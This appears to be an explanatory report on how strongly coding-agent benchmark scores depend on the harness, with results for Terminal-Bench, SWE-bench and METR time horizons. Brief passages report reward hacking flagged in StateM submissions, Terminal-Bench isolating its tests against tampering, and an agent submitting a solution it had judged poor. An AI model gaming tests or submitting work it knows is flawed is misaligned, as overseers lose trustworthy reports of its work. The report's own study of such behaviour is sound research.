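# How much one model's coding benchmark score depends on the agent harness

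## Coding benchmarks, agent harnesses and the idea of a capability ceiling

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, each with an automatic check on whether a solution works. Companies that build large language models use these benchmarks to compare their models with rivals', and outside testers use them to track progress. The score is usually a pass rate, the share of task attempts that pass the benchmark's tests.

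A language model can't attempt such a task by itself, because it only takes in and produces text. To open a file, run a program or save a change, it needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), which is software that carries out the model's requests on a computer and returns the results. The harness supplies the tools, manages how much of the earlier work the model can see, runs the loop of actions and determines when the attempt ends. The model and harness together make up a coding agent.

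Every score on a coding benchmark reflects both the model and the harness it runs in. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 has a pass rate of 83.4% in Codex CLI, a harness from OpenAI, which also makes the model, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's own team. The two results are 5.2 points apart on the same tasks, with a margin of about two points on each. A model's spread is the difference in percentage points between its best and worst scores across harnesses on the same tasks. People disagree about how large the spread usually is, and this matters most to anyone who treats a low score as evidence that a model can't do something.

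### One task through the harness

In an invented but typical task, a user of a Python date library has reported that the parser crashes on 29 February. The agent receives the report and a copy of the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code.

The harness first gives the model a prompt. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the one that the research institute uses in its own test runs. It contains the bug report, the repository, the available tools and the token budget (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). It also tells the model not to modify the tests. The repository's own tests determine whether a fix passes, so a model that renamed a function while tidying up could write a correct fix and still fail. Omitting one sentence from the prompt can therefore lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to programming skill.

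The harness then calls the model, sending the prompt along with settings such as how much reasoning the model should do before it answers. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses used on Terminal-Bench fix or adjust the reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can neither inspect nor correct.

The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to search the code for the parser. It can only request what the harness offers. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source harnesses and found that the number of tools the model can call ranges from zero (Aider, where the human user does the navigating) to 37 (Moatless Tools). That range probably overstates the difference in what models can do, because Rombaut found the same four kinds of action (reading, searching, editing and executing code) wherever the harness gives the model autonomy, and a plain command line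 covers all four.

If a search prints 400 lines, the harness determines how many of them reach the model and in what form, and crude truncation can remove the one line that mattered. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this selection and formatting as a separate design layer, since the format of listings, logs and error messages affects what the model does next. A harness can also add information. Epoch AI's harness appends a reminder of the remaining token budget after every turn.

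The model then edits a file, runs a test, reads the failure and edits again. A simple harness resends the whole history with each model call, so if every turn adds k tokens, the nth call contains about nk tokens and all n calls together contain k × n(n+1)/2. After a hundred turns of 2,000 tokens each, the last call contains 200,000 tokens and the running total is about 10 million. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so on long tasks the harness has to cut, shorten or summarize the history. Developers call this compaction, and Rombaut found seven distinct strategies for it among the 13 harnesses. If a summary omits that the model has already ruled out a file, the model will go back to that file.

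The loop also varies. Seven of Rombaut's 13 harnesses rely mainly on a plain cycle of thought, action and observation, usually called ReAct. Others plan before executing, start over after a failed attempt, or explore a tree of candidate fixes and pick one. Eleven of the 13 combine several of these approaches, so harnesses are hard to sort into types.

An attempt ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it exhausts its budget, the limit on time, tokens, turns or money for one attempt. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of fresh input and output and 20 million tokens of cached input (text the system has already processed once). When a model passes either limit, the harness submits the code as it stands. Epoch AI has seen this only in odd cases, such as a model stuck in a loop, but a tighter budget could also cut off a model that was close to a correct fix.

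Grading belongs to the benchmark. Its tests run on the changed code, and the attempt passes or fails as a whole.

Rombaut chose not to run benchmarks because so many of these choices differ at once that a score would mix the effects of the harness's design with those of the model, the prompt and incidental settings such as cost caps. Rombaut points to an earlier study with the same problem. It compared OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another harness, Prometheus, running DeepSeek-V3, so readers cannot tell whether a difference in behaviour came from the harness or the model.

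### SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench

The date-parser task resembles those in SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 tasks drawn from real issues and code changes in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. According to Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the Verified version is a 500-task subset, created with OpenAI, in which people confirmed that the issue is clear, the tests are correct and the task is solvable. Ninety-three software developers checked the tasks, with three assigned to each. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests used to grade its work.

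Scores reported for the same benchmark don't always cover the same tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect on scores seems tiny. Epoch AI calculates that its exclusions would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on a public leaderboard.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best models score close to its maximum, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". The benchmark still matters for understanding harness effects because many of the published comparisons used it.

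Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a test script and a container, which is an isolated computer system with its own files and programs. According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, every task also comes with a human-written solution, which shows that the task is possible. The agent works by typing commands, and the tests check the final state of its work, regardless of how it got there. By version 3.0, that work could be a database snapshot, a formal proof, a compiled program or a musical score. Terminal-Bench's release notes explain that the tests in that version run in a separate container from the agent's, which blocks many ways of tampering with the grading. The agent has open internet access but is told not to look up solutions, and its prompt includes the time limit.

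The benchmark changes often. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, from a data company that supports the project, gives this history:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks with more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and much harder task set |
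| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others repaired |

Some of the revisions address tasks that became unreliable over time. Merrill and Shaw (2025) describe a version 1.0 task that required the agent to download a YouTube video. Because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Version 2.1 followed an audit by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, who report in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 of the 89 tasks had defects. Version 4.0 gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and frontier models then rarely or never ran out of time.

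A Terminal-Bench score means little without a version number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in the company's own Claude Code, scored 83.8% on version 2.1, 33.8% on 3.0 and 44.5% on 4.0. The maintainers have since adopted a rule for numbering versions. A change in the first digit means that testers must rerun everything, according to Terminal-Bench's notes on 4.0, while a change in the second means that they only have to regrade stored results. A version 4.1 would therefore keep the tasks and limits of 4.0 and change only the grading. The project's run instructions specify version 4.0.0.

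Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaves little room for higher scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% on its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) page, and it no longer runs new models on that version. The same model leads on version 4.0 with 64.8%.

### The harnesses that recur

Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, has separate settings for the harness and the model. Its makers call Harbor itself an evaluation harness, but in a different sense, since it launches and grades agents and does none of the work described above. AISBench's *Harbor Terminal-Bench* guide lists Terminus 2, Claude Code, OpenHands, Aider and Codex CLI among the built-in harnesses, and users can add their own.

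Some harnesses, called shipped agents, are products in their own right. One is Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without publishing the source code, so Rombaut had to leave it out, and outsiders can't simply read how it manages context. Testers also run other companies' models in it, including the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

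Codex CLI is OpenAI's equivalent. It comes with its own tools for running commands and applying patches to files, and Epoch AI had to add guards to stop its test software from overriding those tools.

Bin and colleagues group Google's Gemini CLI with Claude Code and Codex CLI as tools that run commands, read the output, inspect project files, ask the user for approval and confine the agent to a sandbox.

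A neutral harness is one not built for a particular developer's models. OpenHands, an open-source project, is the most elaborate of those that come up repeatedly. It coordinates a terminal, a code runner, a browser and other tools in a shared workspace, logs events, and lets one agent delegate work to another.

The other two are minimal harnesses, which give the model little more than a command line in a loop. mini-SWE-agent comes from the group behind SWE-agent, an earlier and more complicated harness, and Rombaut included it as a baseline. Terminus 2, built by the Terminal-Bench team, gives the model a terminal session. Vals AI ran its top-scoring models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2, so its ranking compares those models on the same harness.

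Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0 lists 23 models, each in only one harness. Claude models run in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex CLI, xAI's Grok models in Grok Build, and two Gemini Flash models in mini-SWE-agent. The table can rank these model-harness pairs, but it can't show how much any one model's score varies between harnesses.

### Elicitation, inability claims and ceilings

Someone choosing a coding tool may not care how much of a score comes from the harness, since they will use the model and harness together. But it matters for safety testing. Developers and government testers examine whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a defended computer network. When a model fails these tests, they sometimes make an inability claim, which is a conclusion from those failures that the model cannot do a given dangerous thing.

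Success in such a test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into the network without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been held back by a poor prompt, a missing tool, a summary that omitted the key finding, or too little time. Elicitation means ruling out these other explanations by getting the model to show the most it can do, and a large part of that is improving the harness.

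A model's capability ceiling is the highest pass rate it could reach in any harness that a capable user could build or obtain. If s(m, h) is the pass rate of model m in harness h, the ceiling is the largest value of s(m, h) over all such harnesses. Nobody can try them all. A test in one harness gives a lower bound on the ceiling but doesn't show how much higher the ceiling might be.

A model's benchmark score sometimes falls noticeably short of what the model can do. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified runs, retested key models, and reported that their performance improved significantly. Because all three changed together, the improvement can't be attributed to the harness alone, but it shows that the older scores weren't the models' limits. A smaller example comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12.4%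 and struggled to stay within its maximum output length. The maintainers had left a more generous output setting switched off, and they say it might have helped. The score partly reflects the test setup, but nobody has measured how much.

On one view of the evidence, changing the harness shifts a model's score by many points, sometimes as much as changing the model would, so a result from a single harness is weak evidence about the model alone. On the other view, competent harnesses give a capable model nearly the same score, and the large gaps come mostly from faulty setups, tight budgets and chance.

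## The case that the harness decides much of the score

People who hold the first view think a leaderboard line such as "Model M, 65% on SWE-bench Verified" names only part of what the benchmark tested. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the score measures a whole system, so comparing two scores means comparing two systems. A reader can infer little from the score about whether M would solve the same task in another harness. The researchers work at Tessl, a London company, and have built their own harness, so they have some stake in harnesses mattering. But most of their evidence is public, so anyone can check it.

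They describe the complaint as one of discriminant validity, a test's ability to separate what it is meant to measure from other things that affect the result. A benchmark that runs each model in one harness can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. This would be a minor problem if each harness added or removed the same number of points for every model. In the earlier notation, s(m, h) would equal a(m) + b(h), and any single harness would rank the models correctly.

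Gorinova and colleagues argue that a harness's effect depends on the model and so isn't additive. A developer may have trained a model on particular conventions for calling tools, so a harness can suit one model and hamper another. They cite Fan and colleagues, who found that one harness made three to seven times better use of its token budget with some models than with others. Fan's team also found that swapping the model inside a fixed harness changed the share of solved tasks by a factor of two to three, which is at least as good an argument for the importance of the model as for that of the harness.

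They propose that leaderboards require every submission to state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a fingerprint of the computer environment, and to include at least one run that changes something other than the model. Epoch AI already reports model-agent combinations on its *Terminal-Bench* page because the agent can affect performance. The extra run matters more than the labels, though, because readers can't tell from labels alone how large that effect is.

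### Claude Opus 4.6 in ten harnesses

The main evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many teams ran the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table below uses the rows that Gorinova and colleagues reproduce from the official leaderboard. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, a third-party copy, matches those rows wherever the two overlap and adds MAYA-V2.

| Harness | Maker | Pass rate (%) | Margin (points) |
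|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | ForgeCode | 79.8 | ±1.6 |
| Capy | Capy | 75.3 | ±2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | KRAFTON AI | 74.7 | ±2.6 |
| MAYA-V2 | not listed | 72.1 | not listed |
| TongAgents | Bigai | 71.9 | ±2.7 |
| Droid | Factory | 69.9 | ±2.5 |
| Crux | Roam | 66.9 | not listed |
| Mux | Coder | 66.5 | ±2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench | 62.9 | ±2.7 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 58.0 | ±2.9 |

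The highest and lowest scores are 21.8 points apart, or about 19 of the 89 tasks. Neighbouring rows are too close to rank with confidence, but the margins of error are far too small to explain the full spread. Without the highest and lowest rows, the spread is still 12.4 points. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives ForgeCode 81.8 with the same model, and none of the three sources explains the difference.

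Codesota's list also compares different models in the same harness. In ForgeCode, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4%. The 3.4-point spread among these three rival companies' models is less than a sixth of the spread for Opus 4.6 across harnesses. This is probably the best single comparison supporting the view that the harness decides much of the score.

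The list also supports the claim about interaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 8.3 points in TongAgents, was about level with it in Terminus-KIRA (74.8% against 74.7%), and trailed it by 1.4 points in ForgeCode. A tester who used only one harness could therefore have reported a clear win for Gemini or a tie, depending on the harness.

But those models were close in ability to begin with. Lee and colleagues also list results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model, and there the model matters much more:

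| Harness | Opus 4.6 (%) | Haiku 4.5 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 | 33.7 | 41.0 |

The best listed Haiku result in any harness is 37.6%, about 20 points below the worst Opus result. On these figures, a harness can change the ranking of models of similar strength, but it doesn't make a weak model perform as well as a strong one.

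Haiku's scores range from 13.9% in OpenHands to 37.6%, a spread of 23.7 points. It scored less than half as much in the elaborate OpenHands as in the minimal mini-SWE-agent (29.8%), so a more elaborate harness doesn't reliably raise scores. Lee and colleagues open their paper by citing an earlier study in which changing the harness produced a sixfold gap on one benchmark. Such ratios can mislead when scores are low. Haiku's best score is 2.7 times its worst and Opus's is only 1.4 times its worst, although the two spreads are nearly equal in points.

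### What the higher-scoring harnesses do differently

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's leading result from its public code and suspect that the score depends on unpublished components. Terminus-KIRA is easier to study because its code is open and it replaces identifiable parts of Terminus 2.

Terminus 2 uses its prompt to instruct the model to write commands as structured text, which the harness then parses. Terminus-KIRA replaces this with the tool-calling format built into the model's interface, which presumably means fewer malformed requests. It also caps the output that reaches the model at 30 kilobytes. When the model marks a task complete, Terminus-KIRA shows it a checklist for reviewing the work from several perspectives before it confirms.

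With these changes, Opus 4.6 scored 11.8 points higher than in Terminus 2, and Haiku 4.5 5.4 points higher. The leaderboard gives only total scores, so the contribution of each change is unknown. The checklist may even hurt on some tasks. In some transcripts that Lee and colleagues collected, the agent solved the task early and then spent another 15 to 40 steps verifying it, because every new check cancelled the pending confirmation and brought the checklist back.

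Lee and colleagues wanted to automate this kind of improvement. Their system, Meta-Harness, keeps the tested model fixed and searches for the harness H that gives it the highest expected score:

H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of what the model did on it in harness H, and r is the score. In practice, the search is a loop in which a coding agent (Claude Code running Opus 4.6) reads the source code, scores and full transcripts of earlier harnesses, guesses why they failed, and writes a new one. A separate program tests the new harness and saves the results for the agent to read in the next round. In the Terminal-Bench run, the agent read a median of 82 files per round.

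That run began from Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and its first six candidates all did worse than the Terminus-KIRA baseline. The first two combined bug fixes with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself. The search agent concluded that the prompt was making the model delete things it still needed.

The seventh candidate kept the existing harness code and added one step. Before the first model call, it ran a single shell command and put the output into the prompt. The output listed the working directory, the files there, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. This step took about 80 lines of code and saved the two to four turns that agents typically spend exploring their environment. The final harness scored higher than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks. These tasks needed specialised software, such as bioinformatics libraries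 or chess engines, that an agent can't assume is installed.

With Opus 4.6, the harness scored 76.4% and Terminus-KIRA scored 74.7%. With Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. The 1.7-point gain with Opus is smaller than the margin of error on Terminus-KIRA's score. The searching agent's diagnoses also rest on little data. Scores in its log move in steps of 1.1 points, about one task in 89, which suggests that each candidate got roughly one attempt per task. At that sample size, the standard error on a score near 64% is about five points, close to the 5.6-point drop that led the agent to blame the cleanup prompt.

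Lee and colleagues tuned and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks. They defend this as standard practice on a small, expensive benchmark that several teams already optimise for, and they checked the code by hand and with an automatic search for task-specific text. Those checks would catch a harness that recognises a task and supplies the answer, but not general habits that happen to suit these 89 tasks. The paper's mathematics experiment is a better test. They kept 200 problems out of the search, and the resulting harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models. So automatic search can produce gains that carry over to new problems, but the coding experiment didn't test for that.

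### StateM and gains larger than a model upgrade

In *StateM*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) report gains of roughly nine to ten points for three GPT models from changing only the harness. StateM adds a control layer to Codex. A file called a runbook divides the work into phases such as planning, execution, review and handoff. When the model enters a phase, StateM gives it that phase's instructions and a record of progress. To leave the phase, the model must issue a command that triggers a set of checks. If a required check fails, the model stays in the phase and can fix the problem. If the model tries to stop early, StateM returns the list of unmet obligations and prompts it to continue.

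Some of the checks run a command and test the result, which provides real evidence, while weaker ones only require the model to affirm that it has done something.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must set up a server so that code pushed to it appears on a web page. GPT-5.5 in plain Codex could configure every part, but it failed all five attempts because it didn't reliably test that the parts worked together. With StateM, which made it copy the repository, commit a change, push it and fetch the page before finishing, it passed all five. This is a convincing example of what supporters of this view mean by hidden capability, because the model already had the skills and lacked only the procedure.

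The results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were as follows:

| Model | Without StateM (%) | With StateM (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 92.1 | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.9 | 95.3 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7 | 85.4 | +8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, same runbook | 82.7 | 82.0 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adapted runbook | 82.7 | 88.1 | +5.4 |

Adding StateM to GPT-5.5 raises the score by nine points, compared with 1.8 points for switching from GPT-5.5 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary Codex. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model does not appear to be the main bottleneck in these settings.

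The 95.3% is a raw score of 424 passes in 445 attempts. The authors agree that four of the passes should not count, which gives 94.4%. Reviewers flagged nine in all for possible reward hacking (passing the tests without properly doing the task), and excluding all nine would give 93.3%. As of 11 August 2026, the maintainers had not added the submission to the leaderboard. Even 93.3% is more than eight points above the reference, but reviews can lower reference scores too. A public Codex submission for GPT-5.6 Sol at a different reasoning setting fell from 83.4% to 76.2% after review.

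A more serious concern is that Qin and colleagues developed the runbook on Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself, using GPT-5.5 and turning observed failures into new instructions and checks. They barred the use of hidden tests, published solutions and task names, and they froze the runbook before trying it on GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 results therefore test whether the runbook works with a new model, but not whether it works on new tasks.

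The paper acknowledges that knowledge of the grading can leak into the runbook. In the DNA insertion tasks, the tests require the left-most valid insertion point, but the task description never mentions this convention. A runbook revised after repeated passes and failures can end up following the convention without anyone reading the tests. One of these tasks went from no passes in five attempts to five. That improvement adds only 1.1 points to the total, so this leak alone can't explain a nine-point gain, but similar leaks may be hard to spot in other tasks.

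Qin and colleagues did test new tasks on another benchmark, BusinessBench, which covers office and software workflows. They built a separate runbook for each family of tasks, using some examples for development and holding back others. Performance rose by 5.6 points on the development examples. On the unseen ones, it rose by 0.6 points when each family counted equally and by 1.3 when each example did. Two families gained an average of about ten points on unseen examples, but they call that comparison exploratory, and two other families got worse overall. If the Terminal-Bench gains shrank in the same proportion on new tasks, a nine-point gain would become one or two points. That is only a rough guide because BusinessBench is a different kind of test, but it is the closest thing to a check in the paper.

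For the GPT models, Qin and colleagues took the reference scores from published results instead of rerunning them. The GPT-5.5 reference used Codex 0.125.0 and their GPT-5.6 Sol submission used 0.144.1, so ordinary updates to Codex could account for some of the differences. For DeepSeek they ran the baseline themselves, and the unchanged runbook didn't improve on it. The runbook helped only after they spent another $37 adapting it to DeepSeek's failures on the same benchmark. This fits the claim that harness and model interact, but the 5.4-point gain again comes from tasks they had tuned on.

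### Entries from the harnesses' own makers

The main weakness of this view is that most of the Opus 4.6 rows came from the harnesses' own makers rather than from a controlled experiment. As Gorinova and colleagues point out, differences in model capability can't explain the spread because the model is the same in every row, but harness design may not explain all of it. Teams can choose different reasoning settings, which the rows don't record and which Gorinova and colleagues say can change the quality of the output.

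Teams also put different amounts of work into the benchmark. Lee and colleagues cite public accounts of repeated tuning on Terminal-Bench by the makers of ForgeCode, Terminus-KIRA and Warp. A team that tries many versions and submits the best one benefits from a better harness, familiarity with the tasks and some luck. If the makers of the lower-scoring harnesses did less of this, part of the 21.8-point gap comes from extra practice on the benchmark.

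The score in the lowest row looks especially unreliable. When the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 faulty tasks for version 2.1, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, more than any other pair in the team's comparison. If that figure is in percentage points, the pair would now score about 70%. ForgeCode might also have improved on the repaired tasks, so the new gap is uncertain. But Claude Code's low score depended partly on broken tasks, which makes it weaker evidence about the harness than it seemed.

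A controlled test would change only the harness and hold the model, its settings, the tasks and the budget constant. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) came closer to this by changing a single instruction in a harness built around Codex. The new wording encouraged the model to stop and report when it met difficulties, and a script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, the average efficiency score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the changes were small and went in both directions. The version with the new wording also used more tokens, so the test didn't hold token use constant.

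One instruction is a much smaller change than a whole harness, and the result doesn't contradict the leaderboard. Rodionov also cites a broader comparison by Bandel and colleagues, who ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks without customising the designs for each benchmark. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the agent design did, although the design still mattered for any given model.

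## The case that competent harnesses score much the same

People who hold the second view expect a capable model to get nearly the same score in any harness that works properly. They prefer studies in which one team ran the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks, and they put little weight on leaderboard entries from teams that tuned their own harnesses. They accept that a badly connected harness can ruin a score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the same harness scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected.

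One reason to expect similar scores is that a plain command line already covers the basic actions, so the extra tools in a richer harness may save effort without letting the model do anything new. Liu and Han cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which capable models did as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, and at lower cost.

### METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex CLI

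METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do without human help, reports its results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR runs each task six times, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

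METR mostly uses two harnesses, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe, which adds deliberation before each action. In Triframe, one call to the model (the adviser) suggests a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the action with the highest rating.

Some readers of METR's results suspect that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex CLI than in METR's own harnesses, given how much work has gone into the two products. In February 2026 METR tested this by measuring Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex CLI, to compare with the time horizons it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Codex CLI is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, with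 instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

METR then looked for technical faults by reading transcripts from tasks where the shipped agents had done far worse than its own harnesses. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. Because METR searched tasks where the shipped agents had done worse, the rescoring probably helped them more than it helped ReAct or Triframe.

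METR used a bootstrap to see how much the result depended on the particular tasks. This method treats the existing results as a stand-in for all the results METR could have collected, and draws a new sample from them at random, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others drop out. For its time horizons, METR (2026) samples task families, tasks and individual runs this way, recalculates the horizons, and repeats the process many times.

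Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, almost an even split. With GPT-5, Codex CLI beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe came out ahead of the shipped agent in roughly 85%. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which requires a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

The transcripts also contained odd behaviour. GPT-5 in Codex CLI often ended with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering, for example, to commit its changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited the number of queries to a function, Opus sometimes used most of them in an automated script that never printed the results.

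METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as they go, whereas its tasks run unattended. That would make Claude Code and Codex CLI competent harnesses in a setting that doesn't suit them. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could improve them moderately. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might plausibly work better with Codex CLI than GPT-5 did, but doubts the switch would more than double the time horizon. Rerunning Claude Code with four times the tokens barely changed its result.

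An earlier test fits the idea of equal harnesses less well. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness and less than an hour in Codex CLI. The two runs did not use exactly the same tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Together, METR's tests give good reason to doubt that shipped agents beat its harnesses by much, but they are weaker evidence that all competent harnesses perform alike.

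### How large a difference the tests could miss

"No significant difference" can mean that two harnesses are equally good or that the test was too imprecise to tell them apart. METR's win shares don't show which is true here. A win share of 50.7% puts the best estimate of the difference near zero, but the true difference could still be large in either direction.

The intervals around single time horizons are wide. In January 2026 METR put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. In both cases the top of the range is about four times the bottom. (METR corrected a fitting mistake in March that affected its estimates.)

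The interval for the difference between two harnesses should be narrower than their separate intervals suggest, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise both results. METR makes this point in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, describing the uncertainty in different measurements as highly correlated. But METR's comparison of harnesses gives no interval for the difference, so a reader can't tell whether the comparison rules out a gap of 10% or only one of 100%.

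Another METR comparison suggests that modest harness effects can easily go unnoticed. When METR moved from its old testing software, Vivaria, to a framework called Inspect, it tested five models on the same tasks in both. The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and that of GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0. Both changes were well within the wide bootstrap intervals. Yet when METR compared the scores task by task, both models had done significantly better under Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts.

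Liu and Han designed their study to meet this objection. They ran models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many runs with the same setup. For each pair of harnesses, they calculated a 90% interval for the difference in pass rate and checked whether the whole interval lay within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. Intervals from −4 to +3 and from −12 to +11 both contain zero, for example, but the first makes a difference of more than five points unlikely, while the second is compatible with a difference of more than ten points in either direction.

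On the larger of the two task sets, which had 445 scorable tasks, eight of the twelve differences were within five points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though one sends the model the most text at each step and the other the least. This is the best evidence for the second view because it supports similarity directly, rather than relying on a failure to find a difference.

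Some pairings of model and harness are exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its responses there were sometimes cut off at the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't continue them. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han conclude that no harness is better for all models, but that doesn't rule out large effects on particular ones.

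### Three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2

SWE-Bench Pro is a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer tasks in several programming languages. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the benchmark and then tested three open-weight models on all 642 remaining tasks in three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another coding agent. mini-SWE-agent kills any command after 30 seconds. The other two have no such limit and offer dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files.

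| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3, the 95% intervals for the differences between harnesses all lie within 2.8 points of zero, so a large overall effect on this benchmark is unlikely. For Kimi K3, only the gap between Pi and OpenCode is significant. Part of that gap arose because Pi and OpenCode supplied a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one used in grading. When an agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version, the grader crashed and the attempt counted as a failure. This happened to Kimi K3 five times in Pi and twice in OpenCode. If all seven attempts had passed, the gap would have been about 1.2 points instead of 1.7.

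Inkling, by contrast, scored 5.8 points lower in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Two of Inkling's attempts crashed because of the Node mismatch, but both were in OpenCode, so correcting for them would slightly widen the spread in its scores.

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in results goes with each factor. They score each attempt as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In simplified form, the calculation divides each result into these parts:

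result = overall average + task + model + harness + model–harness interaction + residual

The task term covers how hard a task is for all nine combinations, and the interaction covers a harness that suits one model better than another. The shares of the total variance are as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7 |
| Model | 2.65 |
| Harness | 0.29 |
| Model–harness interaction | 0.36 |
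| Residual | 65.0 |

The harness's tiny share of the variance understates its effect. Single passes and failures vary so much that even the model's share is tiny, although Kimi K3 averaged about 8.5 points more than Inkling. The model's share is about nine times the harness's, but variance is in squared units, so in percentage points the typical difference between models is about three times the typical difference between harnesses. If the interaction is added to the harness's share, the ratio falls to about two.

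Some of the 65% residual is luck that would change on a second attempt. Some may come from a harness helping with certain tasks and hurting on others, effects that would cancel out in the overall pass rate. The study can't separate the two because each combination made only one counted attempt at each task.

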